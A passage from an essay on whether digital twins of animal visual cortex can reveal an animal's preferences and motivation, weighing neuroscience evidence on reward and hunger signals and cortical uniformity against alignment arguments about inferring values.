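Suppose a third image, C, also produces the features (1, 0). The first animal likes A and C equally, and the second dislikes them equally. An animal whose preferences depend on the image only through this area cannot prefer A to C or C to A. Researchers could use a twin to search for such pairs, much as they already do to find changes to an image that leave a single neuron's response the same.

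Images that produce merely similar responses are harder to interpret. If the value is a weighted sum with weights $w$, the difference in value between two images can be no larger than

$$\lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert f(s_1) - f(s_2) \rVert$$

The twin supplies one factor, how far apart the responses are. The other factor, how strongly the animal cares about the features, is part of $u$. An animal with weights of (200, −100) cares a hundred times as much about the same slight difference as one with weights of (2, −1).

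The condition "only through this area" is strict. The visual pathway that bypasses the cortex leads to the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which, according to Asterisk, quickly detects motion, faces and threats. Two images that evoke the same responses in a patch of visual cortex might evoke different ones in the colliculus or in cortical neurons that nobody recorded. They might also differ in responses that the twin predicts badly.

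Learning weakens the limit further. Mineault and colleagues describe the twins feasible today as static snapshots. If practice teaches an animal to see a difference between two images that it used to miss, $f$ has changed, and the old twin will wrongly predict the same response to both. The model also assumes that $f$ stays the same when the animal is hungry or expects a reward. If $f$ changes in those states, the responses could carry some evidence about goals.

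Twins might be more useful for predicting how a new preference will spread. Suppose an animal starts out indifferent to everything, with all its weights at zero. It then has a good experience with image A, and its brain adds a multiple $c$ of A's features to the weights. The value of any other image $s$ is now

$$u(f(s)) = c\, f(A) \cdot f(s)$$

An image with features (0.8, 0.6) gets a value of $0.8c$, while image B gets zero. Someone with a good twin could predict that the animal's new liking for A will carry over to the first image but not to B. If the experience with A was unpleasant, $c$ is negative and the animal will avoid the images it would otherwise have sought. The 0.8 can be computed from the twin, but the sign of $c$ depends on whether the experience was pleasant. Real learning rules are more complicated, but an account of how values generalise will probably need both the visual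 features and the effect of experience.

### Adding behaviour

Recording what the animal chooses as well as what it sees would help. In the toy example, one choice between A and B is enough to tell the two animals apart. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a complete record of behaviour cannot be split uniquely into a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planning method, which turns that into action.

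To see why, suppose another animal has weights of (−2, 1) and always picks the image with the *lowest* value. It gives A a value of −2 and B a value of 1, so it picks A. It always makes the same choices as the first animal, although it wants the opposite. Most people would dismiss this animal as absurd because they assume that animals roughly do what serves their own ends, which nobody can infer from the choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers have to add what the two call normative assumptions, such as a view on which of an agent's actions count as mistakes.

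This result also counts against embodied twins and any plan to infer human values from human conduct, but it does not make all these methods equally weak. Choices depend on $u$, so they are good evidence about it under reasonable assumptions, whereas the visual responses in this model do not depend on $u$, whatever we assume about rationality.

### Values need concepts

The strongest argument that representations matter for values is that people seldom care about the light that reaches their eyes. They care about things their brains have to infer from it, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Statisticians call these latent variables, which a model includes but nobody observes directly. If people's values are a function of the latent variables in their own picture of the world, an AI cannot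 learn those values without some grasp of the variables. Wentworth compares trying to do so to learning to imitate a text-search program with no access to text.

In his example of how this could go wrong, an AI shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks which are best. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country, but few of the pictures show it. The person gives low ratings only to the worlds where news photographs show mass graves, so the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

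Better data would help here, but Wentworth thinks there is a harder underlying problem. An AI that adopts the person's picture of the world will inherit its mistakes. If the AI uses a more accurate picture, some of the things the person values may not be in it. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts whose happiness the AI could improve.

This is a good reason not to dismiss representations as irrelevant to alignment. Anyone who wants to specify human values needs some account of human concepts, and a twin models part of how a brain represents the world. But the argument gives little support to twins of early and mid-level vision, because it depends on values being about inferred things rather than sense data, and edges and textures are about as close to sense data as the cortex gets. Wentworth mentions the difference between a real smile and a rictus grin.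 Photographs of the two could match exactly, and V1 and V4 would then respond to both in the same way, but most people would care very much which one they were looking at.

The same example shows a limit of the earlier result about images that produce identical responses. That result covers choices between pictures, but human values mostly concern the world itself. People can care about the happiness of someone they will never meet and whose face they have never seen.

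It is also unclear how much an AI needs brain data to share human concepts. Wentworth expects that even an alien could recognise what people mean by a tree, because examining one tree tells any observer about others. Brain data would be more useful for concepts that depend on human concerns, such as fairness or an insult, but language models already learn a lot about those from text. Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth borrowed the problem's name, adds in a reply to the essay that how to translate between two pictures of the world also depends on the person's preferences. People sometimes find that something they valued does not exist, and they have views on what to do then. An AI would also have to learn those views, which a list of concepts doesn't include.

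### How innate drives might attach to concepts

A model of someone's concepts would not explain why they care about some concepts and not others. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025), he gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that he is stupid. Byrnes argues that the wish to be liked is innate and comes from a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But his understanding of Rita and her remark is a pattern of activity in his cortex, built up by a lifetime of learning. The genome could not have specified in advance which neurons would represent Rita, so the problem is to explain how that pattern triggers the innate circuit.

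Byrnes's answer is circuits that he calls thought assessors. Asterisk says he expects to find them mainly in the striatum and nearby structures. Each one learns to predict a particular signal that the innate circuits send, such as the signal to cry or to flinch. It starts with inputs from many neurons in the learned parts of the brain. Whenever the real signal arrives, it corrects the prediction by increasing the influence of useful inputs and reducing that of the rest. In time, the thought of a political insult can set off an innate reaction even though the hypothalamus doesn't represent political concepts. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. In the notation used above, they would be part of $u$.

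Imprinting is the case most favourable to visual twins, because here Byrnes supposes that an assessor reads visual input directly. A gosling will follow whatever suitable object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is normally its mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the midbrain detects something motherly in view and trains the assessor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. In this account, the assessor stops learning when the critical period ends, and its score then rewards the gosling for staying close to that object.

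If this account is right, a twin of a gosling's visual system would help predict which objects the gosling might mistake for its mother. But two goslings with the same visual system could imprint on different things, one on a goose and the other on a boot. They would then be a real example of the two animals in the table. A researcher would need to look at the assessor's connections or watch where the goslings go to tell them apart.

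Representations play a larger part in Byrnes's account of empathy. Thinking "my stomach is being punched" and thinking "his stomach is being punched" should produce partly overlapping patterns in the cortex, so an assessor that has learned to predict a flinch from the first pattern will respond weakly to the second. As with the spread of preferences, the overlap determines how much of the reaction carries over to another person. Byrnes thinks the same mechanism also contributes to envy and to pleasure at a rival's suffering, depending on what the innate circuits do with the signal.

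All of this is conjecture. Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply enough to know whether his account is correct, and in a later paper on social instincts he still describes his answer as a sketch. Even so, the theory makes clear which representations would be worth modelling. In this theory, empathy comes from an overlap between concepts of oneself and concepts of other people, and a model of V1 doesn't contain either kind of concept.

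### Whether edges and textures are enough

Mineault and colleagues want to model human senses for a more practical reason, to stop AI systems from misreading instructions. They worry that an AI may lack what they call the primitives of the human mind. They also think AI agents will need to take a person's perspective by simulating how that person would react to sights and sounds.

Early vision can help determine what some instructions mean. If a woman asks a robot to paint a door the same colour as her curtains, she means that they should look the same to her. Two paints can reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical to people. A robot with a model of human colour vision could choose a suitable paint, while one that compared wavelengths might reject every available paint.

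However, few of the instructions that worry people about advanced AI are like this. Mineault and colleagues list causality, context and social norms as the primitives. To follow the instruction "don't let the children get hurt", an AI needs to know what counts as a child and as harm, and which risks parents normally accept. Accurate models of edges and textures might make the AI more robust by helping it spot a child in poor light, but they wouldn't help it decide whether to let the child climb a tree.

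The argument therefore needs models of areas much further from the eye, probably in humans, and these are harder to build. Extrapolating from published results, Mineault and colleagues estimate that a twin needs about 3 hours of recording to capture 80% of the explainable variation in macaque V1 and about 26 hours in V4. They expect areas further up to need more elaborate cores, and note that the brain's internal state influences those areas more. Researchers can seldom record from single neurons in human visual cortex. Mineault and colleagues suggest adapting macaque models to humans using non-invasive brain scans. They think human hearing may be easier to model, because work on speech implants could produce plentiful recordings.

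Suppose someone built a twin of the brain areas that represent fairness and loyalty, and that those areas represented the concepts separately from the value a person places on them. Two people could have the same concepts of fairness and loyalty but disagree about whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam, and the twin would fit them equally well.

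## Signals of reward and need in visual cortex

So far the argument has treated a visual area's response as a function of the picture alone. Real visual areas are not like that. Their neurons fire differently when an animal runs, when it expects a drink and, in some areas, when it is hungry. If an animal's wants affect how its visual cortex responds, a good enough model of the responses might reveal something about motivation after all. Let $z$ stand for the animal's internal state. The response is then

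$$r = f(s, z)$$

How much this matters for the objection depends on what $z$ contains. Suppose a thirsty mouse has learned that a striped pattern comes just before a drop of water. When the stripes appear, its visual cortex might become more active simply because the mouse is alert and fidgeting, as it would be if frightened. The extra activity might instead reflect an expectation of water, which the mouse can have even when it isn't thirsty. Or it might reflect the mouse's aim of getting water rather than food or a way out. Arousal, expected reward and aim are easy to confuse because they usually rise together, but only a signal of the aim would show directly what the mouse is after.

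### Movement and arousal

Arousal signals reach the earliest stage of visual cortex. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded about 11,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of six mice. The mice could run on a floating ball, in darkness or in front of a grey screen, while a camera filmed their faces. The neurons were active even when the mice had nothing to look at. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movements together explained 11% of the variation in this activity, and a more detailed description of facial movements explained 21%. Facial movements explained a similar share of the activity recorded with electrodes in other parts of the brain, including the striatum, thalamus and midbrain.

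Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, studied animals performing a task they knew well. Even then, movements dominated neural activity across the whole cortex, especially movements that the task did not require.

Stringer and colleagues also showed their mice 32 photographs, of things such as birds, snakes and mushrooms, to find out how these signals mix with vision. The same neurons carried both kinds of information, but the patterns of activity across the population were almost entirely separate. They overlapped in only one respect, the overall level of activity. The results fit a simple formula:

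$$r \approx g(z)\,f(s) + h(z)$$

Here $g(z)$ is a single number that strengthens or weakens the whole response to a picture, and $h(z)$ is a pattern that accompanies the mouse's movements whatever it is looking at. Multiplying the response by such a number accounted for 89% of the variation in the part of the activity that represents the pictures. The number was fairly predictable from how much the mouse's face was moving.

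State signals of this form would reveal very little about preferences. Suppose, as before, that an animal values a picture by a weighted sum of the features in the response, with weights $w$. The value becomes

$$w \cdot r \approx g(z)\, w \cdot f(s) + w \cdot h(z)$$

If the animal is in the same state when it sees two pictures, the last term adds the same amount to both, and $g(z)$ widens the difference between them without reversing it. An aroused animal might choose faster or more reliably, but it would choose the same picture.

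The formula may leave something out. When the mice were shown no pictures, their facial movements predicted only 31% of the activity that Stringer and colleagues could reliably measure. They suggest that the rest might reflect movements the camera missed, or "internal cognitive variables such as motivational drives". The guess about motivation is reasonable, but they did not test it by making any of the mice hungrier or thirstier.

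### The expectation of reward

The evidence on reward is harder to reconcile with the objection. In a 2006 experiment described by MIT News, Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear implanted electrodes in the primary visual cortex of adult rats and repeatedly followed a light with a drop of water. At first the neurons responded only to the light. After many pairings, a good number of them kept firing after the light went out, until the water arrived. Scientific American's *Skewed Vision* notes that researchers had long thought this area processed visual information without regard to its value.

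Activity in V1 also depends on whether the outcome is good. Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler (2021), in *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes*, found that a cue for a neutral outcome produced lasting activity in V1, but the activity did not mark the time until the outcome. Training with an unpleasant outcome suppressed the lasting activity. So V1 can carry some trace of whether a cue has led to something good, neutral or bad. Someone who built a twin of a trained animal could in principle detect that difference if the twin included activity after the cue disappeared. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that visual responses contain no evidence about what matters to an animal.

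The review *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* describes an experiment on neurons that send acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, to the primary visual cortex (V1) from the basal forebrain, a region deep in the front of the brain. Rats needed this input to learn the interval between cue and reward, but not to reproduce an interval they had already learned. We would expect this if the visual cortex stores a prediction about reward and other parts of the brain signal when a reward has come.

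Later recordings show that reward signals are widespread. In *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analyzed public recordings of 54,039 units (roughly, neurons) in six visual areas of 54 mice. The mice watched a series of photographs and earned water by licking soon after one photograph replaced another. They later saw the same series with no task or water. Souza and colleagues classified about 20% of the units as reward-related because their activity around the time of the reward differed both from their activity during this replay and from their activity on trials when the mouse failed to respond to a change.

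Most of these units fired less after the reward than expected from the comparison trials. This was true of 86% of them in V1 and 51% in the area at the top of the mouse's visual hierarchy. Many were also more active just before the water came than just after, so some of the apparent suppression may be the end of anticipation.

The main weakness of this evidence is that mice have to lick to drink, so responses that seem to reflect reward could reflect licking instead. The water arrived a median of 10 milliseconds after a lick, far too soon to separate the two. Souza and colleagues therefore compared rewarded licks with the many unrewarded ones. At least three-quarters of the reward-related units in each area responded differently to the two kinds of lick, so licking alone is an unlikely explanation. But the photographs also appeared at different times after rewarded and unrewarded licks, so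 the comparison still doesn't isolate reward.

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, had the same problem with the brain-wide map it published in 2025. According to Souza and colleagues, the map includes 75,708 well-isolated neurons, recorded while mice turned a wheel to earn water. Wrong answers were followed by a burst of noise and a time-out. Neurons in widely scattered circuits carried information about reward, but the researchers could not separate the act of licking from a more abstract representation of reward.

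Baruchin, Alleman and Schröder (2023) dealt with licking more successfully, and at an even earlier stage of vision, in *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice*. They recorded from the upper layers of the superior colliculus, which receive signals directly from the eye. In about 20% of the neurons that responded to visual stimuli, the response depended on whether the mouse had received water on the previous trial. Neither pupil size nor movements such as licking explained the effect. However, the experiment shows that a reward just received changes visual responses, which is different from a signal that a reward is coming.

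Together, these experiments are good evidence that early visual areas carry signals related to reward, including signals that, after training, predict when it will come. But predicting a reward is different from wanting it. For example, Robinson and Berridge's rats came to want the salt lever without expecting anything new from it. To find out whether a visual area represents wanting, an experimenter has to change the animal's need while keeping the cue and its meaning the same.

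### Hunger and the response to food cues

Burgess, Ramesh and colleagues did this with hunger in *Hunger-dependent enhancement of food cue responses in mouse postrhinal cortex* (2016). According to *Imaging the effects of hunger on the brain’s response to food cues* (2016), an account from their Boston hospital, BIDMC, they trained mice to tell apart three visual cues. One cue predicted a high-calorie liquid treat, another a bitter liquid and the third nothing. The researchers then imaged the neurons' responses to the cues when the mice were hungry and again after a meal.

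In hungry mice, neurons in the postrhinal cortex, an association area that receives visual information after several earlier stages of processing, responded more strongly to the food cue than to the other cues. This bias disappeared after the mice had eaten, and V1 showed no such bias. The bias was even stronger in nerve fibres from the lateral amygdala, a region that helps an animal learn which cues matter, so much of the postrhinal bias may well come from there.

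People seem to show a similar pattern. *Gating of visual processing by physiological need*, a later review by Burgess, Livneh and colleagues (2017), reports that hunger consistently strengthens responses in human association cortex and the amygdala to pictures of food. Whether the bias in the mouse's postrhinal cortex counts as an effect on "visual cortex" is partly a matter of labels, and Quanta Magazine (2022) does call that area part of visual cortex. Either way, the area is well beyond the early and mid-level vision that most twins cover, which is what matters for the objection. A single negative result in V1 can't rule out a small effect there, or an effect of some other need.

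V1 does respond to a shortage of food, but the response has little to do with wanting food. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, kept male mice on short rations for two to three weeks, until they were at 85% of their normal weight, and then let them eat their fill just before the recording. Their V1 neurons used 29% less energy on the currents that excite them than those of mice that had always had enough food. The neurons were also less precise, and a typical one responded to a 32% wider range of angles. The underfed mice were worse at telling similar patterns apart. Extra leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, restored the neurons' precision.

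Someone who fitted twins to both groups of mice would therefore find a real difference between them. It would show that one group had been short of food for weeks, although those mice were full at the time. Because the change affected responses to plain stripes, it wouldn't be evidence of a special interest in food. It also might not appear in every food-restricted animal. In the follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, a measure of the neurons' selectivity fell by 27% in males, but the 13% fall in females was not statistically significant.

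Experiments that activate the neurons behind a need show more clearly where the bias comes from. Livneh, Ramesh and colleagues studied the insular cortex, which combines taste with signals from inside the body and also responds to food cues differently depending on hunger. When they activated hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, the hunger-like pattern returned, even though signals of fullness from the body also reach the insular cortex. They traced a route from the hypothalamus through the thalamus and amygdala to the insular cortex. Thirst may affect more of the brain, since Allen and colleagues found that cues for drinking set off activity throughout the brains of thirsty mice. Stimulating thirst-sensing neurons brought back both the drinking and the brain-wide activity that had signalled thirst.

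A signal can depend on an animal's needs without indicating what the animal is trying to achieve. BIDMC describes a related experiment in which mice saw some cues for food and others for a mild shock to the feet. Mice that had gone without food for a day often kept looking for food when the shock cue appeared, whereas well-fed mice prioritized avoiding the shock. Researchers could make a fed mouse behave like a hungry one by stimulating its hunger neurons well before it entered the arena. When stimulation began only after the mouse was in the threatening arena, it behaved more like a fed mouse and concentrated on avoiding shocks. The hunger neurons were active in both cases, but the mice pursued different goals. None of the experiments described here has found a signal in early visual areas that distinguishes between such goals.

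### How twins handle an animal's state now

Wang and colleagues' mouse twin already captures a small part of $z$, mainly arousal, through its running-speed and pupil inputs. Stringer and colleagues' results suggest that adding video of the face would be an easy improvement, since facial movements explained about twice as much activity as running, pupil size and whisking.

Anything else in $z$ is likely to be counted as noise. Researchers usually estimate a neuron's noise from how much its responses vary when the animal watches the same film again. If the animal grows less thirsty between showings and the neuron's responses change as a result, that change counts as noise. A twin could then come close to the highest possible score without predicting any effect of thirst, so high accuracy on this measure is not evidence that motivation has little influence on the neurons.

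The mice earn nothing while researchers collect the training data, which also removes much of what an objector would want to see. Souza and colleagues used almost the same situation, a passive replay without water, as their example of activity without a reward signal. A twin trained on passive viewing has had very little chance to learn how expected reward affects the visual cortex. Premise 1 is a fair description of today's twins, but partly because of how researchers train them, and it doesn't mean that the visual cortex is purely sensory.

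### A twin with hunger as an input

Researchers could build a twin that was informative about motivation by combining the methods of Wang and colleagues with those of Burgess and colleagues. They would teach mice which pictures lead to food, then show them those pictures, along with many others, both before and after a meal. They would record from the same neurons each time, in V1 and in the postrhinal cortex. The network would receive the picture, the animal's movements $b$ and a measure of its need $m$, such as the hours since it last ate:

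$$\hat r = f(s, b, m)$$

The test is whether hunger changes the responses to some pictures more than others. Here are some invented average responses for one group of neurons:

| Picture | After a meal | Hungry | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue for food | 10 | 17 | +7 |
| Cue for bitter liquid | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Cue for nothing | 10 | 12 | +2 |

A general 20% increase in arousal would explain the rise from 10 to 12 in every row. The remaining 5 of the 7 points for the food cue would indicate a specific interest in food. Researchers would have to compare hungry and fed sessions in the same mice. If they compared underfed mice with mice that had never been short of food, the loss of precision that Padamsey and colleagues found could be mistaken for an effect of hunger.

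Testing thirst as well as hunger would be a useful check. If hunger strengthened only the response to a food cue and thirst only the response to a water cue, neither arousal nor a general expectation of reward could explain the result. Repeating the salt experiment with a picture in place of the lever would be an even better check, because a new increase in the response would point to present need rather than a remembered reward.

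A twin of this kind would extend what Burgess and colleagues found. Researchers could run it on thousands of pictures that no mouse had seen, find those whose predicted responses depended most on hunger, and show them to real mice. This might reveal which visual features make something look like food to a mouse. They could also run the model in reverse to estimate how hungry an animal was from its responses to known pictures. These results would be knowledge about motivation, so they would refute any version of the objection that says models of visual areas can never provide it.

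However, researchers would have to supply hunger as an input. Nothing in the twin would generate hunger when a meal was late or explain why food should matter more than a soft cloth. The twin would also cover only the needs that somebody had thought to measure. Researchers could let the network infer a hidden state from activity that the known inputs fail to explain, but they would need evidence from outside the visual cortex to tell whether that state was loneliness, a sore paw or a change of posture.

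Suppose one mouse is hungry because it missed a meal, and another has just eaten but an experimenter is using light to activate the hunger neurons in its hypothalamus. If the same bias reaches the postrhinal cortex in both mice, the same twin would fit both with the same hunger setting. A researcher would have to look at the hypothalamus to find out why either mouse wants food.

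## The reply that cortical circuits are repeated across the brain

Visual cortex alone cannot explain why a mouse wants food, but frontal parts of the cortex help a hungry mouse work out where food might be, whether it is worth crossing open ground and when to give up. A defender of twins can argue that visual cortex is a good place to learn how these frontal areas work, because the cortex repeats much the same circuit many times over. On this view, visual cortex is the easiest part to study because experimenters control exactly what reaches the eye, and much of what they learn there should also apply to the frontal areas.

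This reply works only if cortical areas share the features that matter for planning and evaluating, and if a twin captures those features.

### Who makes the argument

The MICrONS programme relied on a limited version of this reply. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the programme in January 2015 with a call for algorithms with human-like proficiency (reprinted in SAM Daily, 2015). In *New funding opportunity*, the programme's manager, Jacob Vogelstein, notes that many theories hold that the cortex processes information in stages and uses the same kinds of representation, transformation and learning rule at each stage. If so, researchers might learn how the whole sequence works by studying a small, well-chosen piece of tissue. But Vogelstein qualifies the claim with "at least within a given sensory modality", and his examples are recognising objects, sounds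 and odours. That would justify generalising from V1 to V4, but not to the frontal cortex.

*A less artificial intelligence*, MIT Technology Review's profile of Andreas Tolias, goes much further. It suggests that if the cortex consists of a few common arrangements of neurons, explaining a cubic millimetre could reveal the building blocks of all cognition. These are the journalist's words, not a quotation from Tolias, although a conference biography says he is looking for the "canonical computations" of cortical circuits.

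The team behind his Enigma Project told Stanford that the model would capture the brain's computational principles "across modalities and conditions". Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight* gives a narrower aim, which is to capture how brains process visual information. Neither account includes the argument that the results will carry over because cortical circuits are alike.

The Thousand Brains Project, which builds AI based on Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex, does make the full argument. On the project's forum, in *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a humanities scholar asked whether the team would model the part of the brain he associated with ethics. Staff replied that they were focusing on sensory areas for now, but expected to understand the prefrontal cortex too as the work progressed, because its columns of neurons are very similar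 to those elsewhere. The project doesn't use digital twins, but a defender of twins could make the same argument.

### Evidence that the cortex is uniform

The idea that cortical circuits are repeated owes a lot to Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that neurons directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He later proposed that such columns perform much the same operation all over the cortex, and that areas differ mainly in their connections. In the late 1980s, Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin drew up a diagram of the shared circuit. In their canonical microcircuit, excitatory neurons amplify a weak incoming signal by exciting one another, while inhibitory neurons limit the activity. They worked this out from recordings in the cat's visual cortex, so the best-known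 diagram of a general cortical circuit is a generalisation from vision.

Comparisons between species provide some support for this reply. Hawrylycz and colleagues (2016) note that a blue whale's cortex has about 50,000 times the surface area of a small shrew's, while cortical thickness varies only two- or threefold. Chen and Macosko argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that copying the same parts also explains how the cortex in the human lineage could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only six million years. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025) write in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* that the same components and patterns of connection recur across cortical areas and mammalian species.

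If the circuits are alike, an area's inputs should largely determine what it does. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, explains that under this theory, a piece of cortex that receives auditory input becomes part of auditory cortex.

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues induced nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to grow into the pathway that normally carries sound. The animals' auditory cortex came to respond to light, and many of its neurons preferred edges at a particular angle, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. In a later experiment, ferrets with one rerouted hemisphere learned to go to one spout for a reward when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. When a light then appeared where only the rerouted hemisphere could process it, they usually went to the spout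 for light, suggesting that the auditory cortex allowed them to see it.

Brain scans of people born blind show activity in the visual cortex when they read Braille, and disrupting that activity with magnetic pulses makes them misread. Parts of this cortex also respond more to spoken sentences than to lists of unconnected words. Sight and hearing both involve finding patterns in sensory input, but following the grammar of a sentence seems a very different job. If tissue that normally handles vision can contribute to it, that tissue must be fairly versatile.

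It does not follow that the visual cortex of a blind person works in the same way as the usual language areas. It might perform some supporting task, such as holding a pattern in memory while other areas work out the grammar. An area can also be versatile without being identical to its neighbours, just as a laptop and a phone can both play music even though studying the inside of one would not show how the other is laid out.

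### Evidence that cortical areas differ

In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean point out that after nearly forty years, neuroscientists still do not agree that there is a canonical circuit. They suspect that the cortex contains a variety of circuits for different elementary operations. They expand on this in a companion FAQ from the same year. Marblestone also wrote the essays that support much of the case for studying reward circuits.

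Marcus and colleagues have several doubts about the ferret experiments. The researchers rerouted input only between primary sensory areas, which might share a way of recognising patterns that frontal areas lack. The auditory cortex kept some of its original properties and produced imperfect vision. Chemical signals that the visual and auditory areas share also helped guide the nerve fibres, and the same signals might not guide them into the prefrontal cortex. As of 2014, they knew of no published report of anyone rerouting vision to an area that different. The evidence from blind people partly answers the first doubt, because language goes well beyond basic sensory processing. But the area that took on a new function in those people was still visual cortex, and nobody has shown that frontal cortex could learn to process visual input.

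The anatomy also varies. Marcus and colleagues report that excitatory neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines as those in the primary visual areas. These spines are the tiny projections where a neuron receives most of its excitatory input. Neurons in the frontal cortex are also more likely to excite one another in loops. In the primary visual cortex, about 75% of the inhibitory neurons belong to a group that includes many fast-acting cells, while in the prefrontal cortex a different group is the largest, at about 45%. Signals within the motor cortex travel mainly from the upper layers to the lower ones, whereas sensory areas also have strong upward connections.

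Columns have turned out to be a weaker unifying principle than Mountcastle hoped. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence in 2005 and doubted that columns have any general function. For example, some species have bands of V1 neurons that favour one eye or the other, while close relatives lack these bands and still seem to see well.

In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared the cell types in two distant areas of the mouse cortex, the primary visual cortex and a frontal area that helps plan movements. They sorted about 24,000 cells by which genes each cell was using. Almost all types of inhibitory neuron appeared in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one.

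This seems to conflict with Chen and Macosko's reading of the whole-brain atlases, which is that cell types vary little across the cortex. The disagreement is partly about how finely to divide the cells. Differences within the cortex look small to Chen and Macosko because they are comparing it with the hypothalamus and brainstem. The distance between regions may also matter. Marcus and colleagues quote a finding that cortical regions have more similar gene activity the closer they are to each other. If cells change gradually from the back of the brain to the front, two areas taken from opposite ends can look as if they contain separate types. That pattern is unfortunate for defenders of twins, because the visual areas are at the back and the areas they want to generalise to are at the front.

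### When a small difference matters

Chen and Macosko compare variations within the cortex to the settings an engineer adjusts in a learning program. They argue that the program is the same and that evolution has merely tuned it for different inputs. This may be right, but changing one setting can produce very different behaviour.

John Murray and colleagues showed in 2014 that cortical areas in monkeys operate on different timescales. A neuron's background activity stayed similar for longer in prefrontal areas than in sensory ones. This suits the areas' functions, since an animal has to update what it sees constantly but may need to keep a plan in mind for some time.

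Stronger excitation between neurons is one possible cause. In a simple standard model, a group of neurons would forget an input with a time constant $\tau$ if its members did not excite one another. If each unit of the group's activity produces $k$ units of further excitation within the group, the time constant becomes

$$\tau_{\text{group}} = \frac{\tau}{1-k}$$

With $\tau$ at 20 milliseconds and $k$ at 0.5, the group's time constant is 40 milliseconds. Raising $k$ to 0.9 makes it 200 milliseconds. When $k$ is exactly 1, the group's activity does not decay, so a circuit that had been passing on the latest image now stores a memory. A researcher who understood the circuit at $k = 0.5$ would know something useful about the one at $k = 1$, including its equation. But the researcher could not tell from measurements of the first circuit that the second had a different $k$, or that the animal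 relied on it to remember anything.

Two patches of cortex can also look alike under a microscope but compute different things. Marcus and colleagues suggest that the overall layout of neurons may be nearly the same across the cortex, while genes and experience set the precise connections differently in each area.

This evidence reasonably supports the reply's premise that cortical areas resemble one another. They share layers, many cell types and probably some ways of learning. The premise is much weaker if it means that understanding V1 is enough to understand the prefrontal cortex, where the evidence for interchangeability is weakest and the measured differences are among the largest.

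### A twin records what a circuit has learned

Even if every cortical area did run the same learning program, a twin of the visual cortex would not contain that program. Let $L$ stand for the learning rule together with the circuit's starting state, $x_a$ for the inputs that area $a$ has received during the animal's life, and $q_a$ for the training signals that told the area how it was doing, such as rewards or errors. The function that the adult area computes is then

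$$f_a = L(x_a, q_a)$$

People who believe that the cortex is uniform believe that $L$ is the same everywhere but that $f_a$ varies, since visual cortex doesn't do what motor cortex does. A twin is an estimate of $f_a$ for one area, made after most of the learning is over.

Many different rules can lead to the same function. Suppose a circuit predicts how many drops of juice will follow a picture, and $w_t$ is its prediction after $t$ trials. It might move its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new result, $d_t$:

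$$w_t = w_{t-1} + 0.1\,(d_t - w_{t-1})$$

Or it might average every result it has ever had:

$$w_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} d_i$$

After 100 trials with two drops each, both circuits predict two drops, and the same twin fits both. The experimenter then gives three drops per trial for the next 100 trials. By the end, the first circuit predicts three drops and the second predicts two and a half. Researchers could not have determined from a twin fitted before the change which of these would happen.

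Byrnes similarly argues that mapping the connections of an adult cortex is mostly like reading off the parameters of a trained network, which gives only indirect evidence of the algorithm that trained it. Twins and wiring maps are different kinds of data, but both describe the result of learning. Mineault and colleagues summarise his broader view that the learned parts of an adult brain are too complicated to understand directly, and that studying the algorithm and the experiences that shaped them is more promising.

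A defender could reply that the result of learning is still evidence about the rule. If neurons in V1 turn out to represent images with as little activity as possible, there is reason to suspect a rule that favors low activity. Researchers could also build a series of twins while an animal learns to tell two patterns apart, and check which rule predicts the changes from one twin to the next. In the juice example, they could soon distinguish the two circuits by fitting a second twin partway through the trials with three drops. This would be a good experiment, but Mineault and colleagues expect models that include learning to need more data than today's twins, and say it is hard to predict how much more.

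IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* shows that the program's targets included learning rules from the start. Finding a general rule by studying sensory cortex was therefore a serious scientific aim. A digital twin that only predicts an adult animal's responses is a poor tool for achieving it.

### If the cortex really is uniform

The reply faces a further difficulty, which gets worse as its main premise gets stronger. If Mountcastle was completely right and $L$ is identical in every part of every mammal's cortex, any difference between two areas, or between the same area in two animals, must come from $x_a$ or $q_a$. Explaining those differences brings us back to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where many of the training signals that matter most for motivation start.

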